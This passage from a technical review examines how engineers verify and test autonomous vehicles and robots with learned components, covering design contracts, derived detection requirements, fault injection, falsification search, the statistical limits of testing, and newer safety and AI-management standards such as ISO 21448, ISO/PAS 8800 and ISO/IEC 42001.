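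According to the same paper, all components in an AGREE model run on one clock. The shuttle's detector and tracker run at different rates, so a model that simply connected them would omit the mismatch between their 33 ms and 50 ms periods. Engineers would have to represent the elapsed time explicitly.

AGREE also assumes that the lowest-level contracts are true, and *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (2016) notes that engineers must verify these by other means. For ordinary software, they can translate the contract into a property of the code and check it, but for the shuttle's detector, the proof would depend on whatever evidence supports its 95% figure.

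### What a neural network can guarantee

Nobody can fully specify a detector or test it on every possible image, so its guarantee is usually either statistical, such as a maximum error rate, or conditional, meaning that it holds only for certain inputs.

Some researchers analyze the rest of the system separately from the neural network. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) gives one contract to a vehicle and its brakes and another to the neural network that classifies camera images. It groups the training data to find regions where small changes to an image are unlikely to change the network's answer. The network's guarantee covers those regions and may need an estimate of uncertainty. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) similarly separates the controller and the vehicle's motion from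 the sensor and neural perception. Established methods can analyze the controller and the vehicle's motion, given an assumption about the output of perception.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* stresses that engineers must keep the conditions on statistical guarantees when combining them. Suppose a detector's distances are accurate enough in 95% of daytime cases, and the planner responds correctly to accurate distances in 99% of cases. Together they work in at least 94% of daytime cases, even if their errors are related. This figure does not cover night-time driving.

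Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how to derive such a guarantee from a safety target for the whole system. His example is an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The software confirms a sign if a neural network finds it in at least six of 12 successive images. The system may miss no more than one sign in 5,000.

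If the network misses a share $p$ of images and the misses are independent, the probability of missing the sign is

$$P(\text{missed sign}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} p^i (1-p)^{12-i}.$$

The rate of missed signs just reaches the limit at $p$ = 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at $p$ = 0.1, which gives about one missed sign in 20,000. An earlier analysis of the system allowed the network to miss 19% of images and required only five detections. With those values, the same method gives about one missed sign in 2,500, twice the permitted rate.

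Pai also corrected the earlier fault tree, which had treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function. A warning can be missing because the network did not recognise the sign, even when all the equipment is working. Aviation fault trees normally assign failure probabilities only to hardware, so Pai had to add insufficient performance by the network as a separate cause.

The formula assumes that misses on successive images are independent, which Pai acknowledges is false. He argues that engineers may use the formula to set the network's requirement but not to verify that the network meets it. This matters because misses can cluster. If a network missed all 12 images on one approach in ten and none on the others, it would still miss only 10% of images, but the system would miss one sign in ten, 500 times the permitted rate. Tests on complete approaches could reveal this clustering,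 but it would take about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign to show with 95% confidence that the system meets its target.

The derivation also assumes that the camera works and is calibrated, and that images arrive uncorrupted and in order. In a complete set of contracts, the camera and the data connection would have to guarantee these conditions. Pai leaves false alarms for later work and says the current requirements are therefore too optimistic.

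### Contracts between the layers of a robot

Contracts can also limit how much a system relies on its AI functions. The delivery robot discussed by Hugues and Cancila uses the Lifelong Exploratory Navigation (LEN) architecture. In *Lifelong Exploratory Navigation*, Mayran De Chamisso, Cancila and colleagues (2021) describe LEN as a stack of separate layers with contracts between them.

The lower layers, which work without AI, turn sensor data into a grid of free and occupied space. They then use this grid to derive a generalised Voronoi graph, a network of routes that stay equally far from the nearest obstacles. Navigation, exploration and the learned decision-making sit above them, and commands then travel back down to the motors.

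Under a contract between the layers, the lower layers might guarantee that every route in the graph is at least 80 cm wide, as long as the robot drives no faster than 1 m/s. The AI function may choose any of these routes. If it requests 2 m/s, it breaks the speed assumption, and the lower layers can reject the request. A poor choice of route then delays the robot but should not cause a collision.

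The layers can also adapt to each other, so the robot keeps working without a reset when someone moves it to an unknown building. However, an AI function that respects the speed limit could still drain the battery by exploring too much, unless a contract also limits its energy use. In 2022, Hugues and Cancila left it to future work to find other causes of emergent behaviour in LEN and to measure its resilience. LEN therefore illustrates contract-based design well, but it is not yet evidence that such design prevents failures.

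### A pilot who does not answer

*Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) uses AADL and AGREE to analyse a learning assistant for pilots of small urban aircraft. The assistant compares positions from satellite navigation, a lidar and motion sensors. It always warns the pilot about large discrepancies and never about normal ones. For discrepancies in between, it uses the pilot's responses to learn when a warning is welcome.

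The contracts covered the assistant and the pilot, and the model included the assumption that the pilot would answer every warning in time. The team then injected a fault by making the pilot stay silent, which violated two requirements. The first was that the pilot responds, so that violation was expected. The second allowed an unreliable sensor to remain in use only if the pilot had disagreed with the warning, the sensor had only just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor had been available in the previous step.

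The model checker found a sequence of two steps that broke this rule:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor in use | unreliable | still unreliable |
| Reliable alternative | available | not needed to show the violation |
| Pilot's response | none | none |

This could happen without any component making a calculation error. The assistant detected the problem but depended by design on a response that never came, much like a Waymo car waiting at a dark traffic light.

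The team's assistant can switch sensors by itself if the error is in the most serious range and the pilot does not respond within five seconds. The errors in the two-step example were in the intermediate ranges, so this rule may not cover them.

The model includes the messages that make learning possible but not the learning algorithm, so it cannot show, for instance, whether a pilot who repeatedly dismisses warnings could train the assistant not to warn about a dangerous intermediate error. The study found a fault in the architecture around a learned function, which is also where Pai found the mistaken fault tree. Neither analysis examined what the learned function might do after training on poor data.

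### Errors and couplings that nobody declared

An architecture model contains only the errors and couplings that engineers have declared in it. For example, no data line, bus or processor binding represents the link between the shuttle's brakes and its dipping camera. Feiler and colleagues give another example, in which one processor heats another nearby. Engineers can use the annex to add such paths by hand, and the tools then follow them like any others, but someone has to identify the paths first, perhaps from an STPA or an incident report.

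Engineers can also leave out a connection deliberately. *Synergistic Simplex* draws a link between two functions only if one depends on the other and can inherit its errors. Suppose the monitor has its own radar and uses the detector's results only as an additional reason to brake. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the monitor can still brake, so engineers could omit that link. If a later update lets the detector overrule the radar, the model needs the link, even though the same data still travel over the same wire.

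The *Safety Annex for the Architecture Analysis and Design Language* reduces how much engineers have to declare. They describe how each component normally behaves and how it can fail, and a model checker works out how the error spreads. If they described the shuttle tracker's arithmetic in enough detail, the model checker would find that a late list produces a wrong position, without anyone declaring that path. It could find the effect of the dipping camera only if the engineers had also modelled the suspension.

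Declared values can also be wrong. If the model lists the detector's response time as 30 ms but the detector actually takes 130 ms in a crowded street, the calculated latency will be 100 ms too short.

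## Testing the assembled system and judging whether it is safe

A test drive through a crowded street would show that the shuttle's detector takes 130 ms there, even if the architecture model lists 30 ms. But many harmful interactions occur only in rare circumstances that an ordinary test drive may never include. Engineers can create these circumstances by injecting faults or by searching for inputs that make the system violate a requirement.

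### Injecting faults

In a fault-injection test, engineers inject a chosen fault at a chosen place and time and compare the outcome with a fault-free run. In the shuttle, they might delay the detector's output by 100 ms for two seconds and record how close the shuttle comes to a pedestrian. If the delay starts just before the pedestrian steps off the kerb, the shuttle may brake too late. The same delay has no visible effect on an empty road, so a badly timed test would make the fault look harmless.

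Engineers usually inject faults into models early in development and into physical hardware once a prototype exists, as *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains. The paper's experiment held the input signals of a learned battery-charge estimator at fixed values, much as a stuck sensor would.

A hardware-in-the-loop test lies between simulation and a test drive. The vehicle's real computer runs the driving software, while a simulator supplies the camera images and moves a virtual vehicle according to the commands. Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, worked with a test bench of this kind. They could delay or drop images, shift the cameras' calibrated positions and flip bits in the processor's registers. With tests that engineers had prepared by hand, the driving software completed these shares of its drives:

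| Images dropped | Following a vehicle | Sharp turn | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 100% | 97.1% |
| 2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 88.8% | 54.6% |

Someone who tested only vehicle following would have concluded that the software copes well with lost images. Bit flips did the most damage in the control software and the least in perception, which Yuan and Kurdahi explain by the control software's direct effect on the vehicle. In the Minecraft agent described earlier, the planner was far more sensitive than the controller, so a ranking from one system may not hold for another.

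Writing such tests takes time, so Yuan and Kurdahi gave a language model additional training to do it. About 89% of its tests then ran successfully, up from 55%. They estimate that using the model cuts preparation from 12 hours to 10 minutes per type of fault. A campaign with 20 types of fault and 1,000 runs would still take 203 hours, down from 440, because the runs alone take 200. The generated tests were somewhat too lenient in the hardest case, where 10% of images were dropped. The software completed 62% of overtaking manoeuvres in the generated tests, compared with 55% in the hand-written ones. Yuan and Kurdahi report no comparison with pure simulation, so their results do not measure how much the real computer adds.

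Published accounts of driving simulation often leave out fault injection. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) found that the reports it reviewed, including a Waymo safety case, mainly covered normal driving and did not mention injected delays or malfunctions. The companies may run such tests without publishing them.

### Searching for a violation

Falsification turns a requirement into a score. If the shuttle must always keep a safe distance from the car ahead, the score for one run is

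$$\rho = \min_t \big( d(t) - d_{\text{safe}}(t) \big),$$

where $d(t)$ is the actual distance at time $t$ and $d_{\text{safe}}(t)$ the required one. A score below zero means that the shuttle came too close at some point.

Suppose the shuttle drives 20 m behind a car, both at 15 m/s, and must never come within 2 m of it. The car brakes to a stop, and the shuttle starts braking at 4 m/s² 0.3 seconds later:

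| The car brakes at | Smallest distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 15.5 m | 13.5 |
| 6 m/s² | 6.1 m | 4.1 |
| 8 m/s² | 1.4 m | −0.6 |

A pass-or-fail test would give two passes for the first two runs and no information about what to try next. The falling score indicates that harder braking brings the shuttle closer to a violation, and one occurs in the third run.

Real tests have too many inputs, such as the speeds and starting positions of several vehicles, for engineers to try every combination, so they need a search strategy. Simulated annealing, for example, changes the inputs at random and keeps changes that lower the score. It occasionally accepts a change that raises the score so that it does not get stuck near a poor solution. Engineers can also use the search to vary when an injected fault starts and how large it is.

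Engineers can replay and investigate a run with a negative score. A search that finds no such run proves very little, because inputs it did not try may still cause a violation. The search also covers only requirements that someone has written down, so it would not have found the factory vehicle that wore out the floor.

### Fewer violations in learned controllers

Yusuf and Gaaloul ran falsification tests on three of the eight systems whose blocks and connections they had counted: a fuel controller, a wind turbine and a steam condenser. The three systems had eight requirements in total, one of which was that the condenser's pressure stay between 87 and 87.5 in the model's units from second 30 to second 35. The tool, S-TaLiRo, ran 30 searches using simulated annealing, with up to 300 attempts in each.

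| | Conventional controllers | Learned controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements violated | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Average number of searches that found a violation | 26.25 of 30 | 18.25 of 30 |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the first row. Its table of results lists eight and six violated requirements, but the difference is two either way.

In a second experiment, Yusuf and Gaaloul compared the condenser's conventional controller with four learned ones. All 30 searches found a violation in the conventional version, after 0.2 seconds on average. For the learned versions, 24 to 29 searches found one, with average times of 59 to 86 seconds.

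The counts do not show whether the learned controllers are safer or the tool is less effective on them, because nobody knows how many violations each version contains. Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that the tool is less effective. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021), which introduced the paired models, likewise found that falsification may not work well on AI controllers because their decision logic differs so much from that of conventional ones. The search times are also hard to interpret. The learned condenser model has more than three times as many blocks, so each simulation may take longer, and the paper does not give the number of simulations needed.

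A fairer comparison would build the same known fault into both versions and count the simulations the search needs to find it. Until someone does this, a low number of violations is weak evidence that a learned controller is safe. The condenser results still count against the learned controllers, since most searches found a violation in every learned version.

### What tests cannot reach

Suppose a system fails in each independent trial with probability $p$. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

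$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 drives without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident only that fewer than about three drives in 1,000 fail. To show that a failure occurs less than once in a million hours, they need three million failure-free hours. A fleet of 100 shuttles running 12 hours a day would take almost seven years to log those hours.

The rule applies only to trials that represent normal use, which excludes falsification because it chooses each input based on earlier results. Finding no violation in 9,000 simulations of such a search does not show that fewer than one drive in 3,000 fails.

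Deliberate tests reach rare events much faster, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten kinds of fault in seven parts of the shuttle, at 20 moments and five severities, make 7,000 tests for a single traffic scenario. At the 12 minutes per run that Yuan and Kurdahi assume, these would take 1,400 hours. Testing every pair of these faults would take about 560 years on one test bench. Carmakers also collect many driving scenarios, but Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, consider it unclear how anyone could tell when they have enough.

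Running more tests in a simulator will not reveal a fault that the simulator cannot produce. If the simulator leaves out the suspension, the shuttle's camera will never dip under braking. A hardware-in-the-loop bench adds the real computer, but the brakes and tyres are still simulated. The wheeled robot that Jäger and colleagues tested stayed within its 1 m limit in simulation but not in reality.

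Frequent updates also limit the evidence for each software version. If the shuttle's developers release new software every six weeks, the fleet of 100 collects about 50,000 hours with each version. Even if there are no failures, this shows only that the version fails less than once in about 17,000 hours. To claim more, the developers have to argue that evidence from earlier versions still applies. The software release that led Waymo's cars to pass school buses is a reason to be cautious about that argument.

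### Premises that no longer hold

Developers cannot rely on tests alone, so they also follow safety standards. Hugues and Cancila argue that the established ones, such as ISO 26262 for cars and ARP4761 for aircraft, do not fit increasingly autonomous systems. These standards treat an accident as a combination of basic events with known probabilities, and they depend on three premises:

- **A human can take over.** An autonomous system may act too fast for this, or have more possible states than a person can follow.
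- **Explicit requirements define each function.** A learned function gets its behaviour from training data.
- **A finite set of requirements fully describes each function.** Engineers can show some general properties of an AI function, but otherwise have to rely on incomplete simulations and tests.

Rueß and Burton reached much the same conclusion in the same year. They add that conventional safety engineering needs well-defined operating conditions, but developers often choose AI because they cannot describe those conditions in advance.

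The premise that a human can take over fails most clearly in an emergency. If a person needed two seconds to take control of the shuttle, it would travel 30 m first, which is more than its stopping distance. For slower decisions, such as whether to cross at an unlit traffic light, a human can still help if one is available.

### Resilience instead of safety?

Hugues and Cancila conclude that developers should aim to make cyber-physical systems that use AI "sufficiently resilient rather than safe". By resilience they mean the ability to cope with internal faults, such as software errors or damaged sensors, and with external problems, such as obstacles or attacks. Their reason is economic. They believe engineers could in principle analyse every interaction between the AI and its platform, but that only industries like nuclear power can devote the time to it. Robots also have little room for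 duplicate hardware, and aiming for resilience might let developers relax requirements for redundancy or sensor quality.

They draw on a dispute about what safety means. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel distinguishes Safety-I, which aims for as few unwanted outcomes as possible, from Safety-II, which aims for as many successful ones as possible. He wants analysts to study ordinary successes too, which people tend to overlook. He argues that a system can have a potential for resilient performance but cannot itself be resilient. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, proposes Safety-III, defined as freedom from losses that the people affected consider unacceptable. Designers achieve it by eliminating, mitigating or controlling hazards.

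These definitions can lead to different judgements. Suppose a shuttle completes 9,999 of 10,000 trips and kills someone on the remaining one. It looks excellent if analysts count successes, and they could learn much from how it handled the difficult trips, but it fails by Leveson's definition. A shuttle that never leaves the depot has no successes to count. Because it causes no collisions, it fails by Leveson's definition only if someone has listed stranded passengers as a loss.

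Hugues and Cancila classify resilience as part of Safety-III, which is hard to reconcile with their advice to assure resilience rather than safety. If resilience is one means of avoiding unacceptable losses, it cannot replace that goal. Suppose the shuttle recovers from 99 of 100 injected faults. Whether this is good enough depends on how often the remaining fault occurs and whom it could hurt, which are matters for a safety assessment.

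The economic argument is also less convincing for machines in public places, because the manufacturer saves the cost of a second sensor while pedestrians who never agreed to the trade-off bear the risk. The overall argument is stronger as advice about priorities. Engineers cannot foresee every interaction, so it makes sense to build systems that limit the damage from the ones they miss.

In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that resilience should come from limits on autonomy. For infrastructure such as power grids, they would leave decisions that take milliseconds to machines, require human approval for decisions with serious consequences, and have people set the goals and limits in a crisis. They acknowledge that stress and too much information impair human judgement in a crisis. Waymo's experience in San Francisco suggests that mandatory approval could also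 fail because a crisis can create more requests than people can answer. Sharma and Pursiainen's proposal is conceptual, and they do not test it.

### What newer standards change

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, for instance because a sensor performs poorly in certain conditions. Hugues and Cancila do not discuss the standard, which was published in the same year as their paper. Rueß and Burton describe its approach, which sorts situations into known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe. Developers try to reduce the known unsafe situations and discover as many of the unknown unsafe ones as they can with a given effort. The approach does not require a complete description of the system.

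ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists several problems in verifying AI, including the lack of a prior specification, limited test coverage and behaviour that engineers cannot separate into parts. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) has identical text. The report also warns that continuous improvement of a model undermines earlier verification. Its suggested safeguards include supervision functions, redundancy and ways to detect when a system should switch to another controller.

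ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), informs developers but sets no requirements. The British standards body BSI still listed it as current in August 2026. A successor, TS 22440, will add requirements, which developers are to use together with existing safety standards, according to the project description in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3 of TS 22440, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples and was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

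For cars, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) in December 2024. Its draft has sections on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems and on how safety work on the AI system interacts with that on the whole vehicle. These sections come close to the boundary that concerns Hugues and Cancila. Better coordination should help, but someone still has to notice that the shuttle's tracker relies on receiving a new list of detections every 50 ms.

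UL 4600, a 2020 US standard for autonomous products, does not assume a human driver. It requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Rueß and Burton also favour safety cases, because a safety case concerns the finished product, whereas many older standards mainly prescribe how to develop it. Sharma and Pursiainen report that under ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024), developers have to verify the transfer of control when a human takes over.

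The criticism of the established standards still holds, but it no longer describes the whole field. The newer documents acknowledge missing specifications and unknown situations while keeping safety as the goal. They do not solve these problems, however, and a developer who follows all of these documents still faces the limits of testing.

### Assigning audit findings to layers

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. An auditor can find that a company meets the standard without establishing that its vehicles are safe. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) proposes a way to connect such audits to the architecture of a cyber-physical system.

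The auditor answers 159 questions about the company's practices, and a fixed set of rules determines whether each practice meets the standard. The auditor also scores how well the company monitors, improves and coordinates each practice, and assigns the practice either to company-wide governance or to one of seven layers: physical actuation, sensing, state estimation, communication, AI decisions, application logic and human supervision. Further rules determine the recommended action for each finding.

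Two findings about the 2023 Cruise collision were equally serious under the standard. The first, on the company's communication about the accident, belongs to governance. The second, on the decision to pull over, belongs to the AI decision layer and calls for tests of the control software. The woman's injuries occurred at the physical layer, but Surve and colleagues place the main weaknesses in governance, perception, decision-making and human supervision.

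Nobody has reported a trial of the method in an operating company. Surve and colleagues invented a robot manufacturer and wrote its records themselves. The invented company met the standard on 143 of the 159 questions, but only 49 of those 143 practices (34%) reached the method's highest level of assurance. Other plausible thresholds and averaging rules gave shares from 22% to 46%. They also applied the method to Cruise after the fact, using public documents that contained enough information for only 51 questions. Fifty of the answers were negative, as one would expect from reports about an accident.

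The method may also be poorly suited to faults between layers. In the invented company, 127 of the 159 answers concerned governance and 32 concerned the technical layers. Each finding counts towards one main category in the summary, although auditors can note other layers or choose "cross-layer". The shuttle's mismatch between 33 and 50 ms could count as a sensing, state-estimation or cross-layer problem, and two auditors might well choose differently. Surve and colleagues have not measured how often auditors agree, and they recommend doing so in real organisations.
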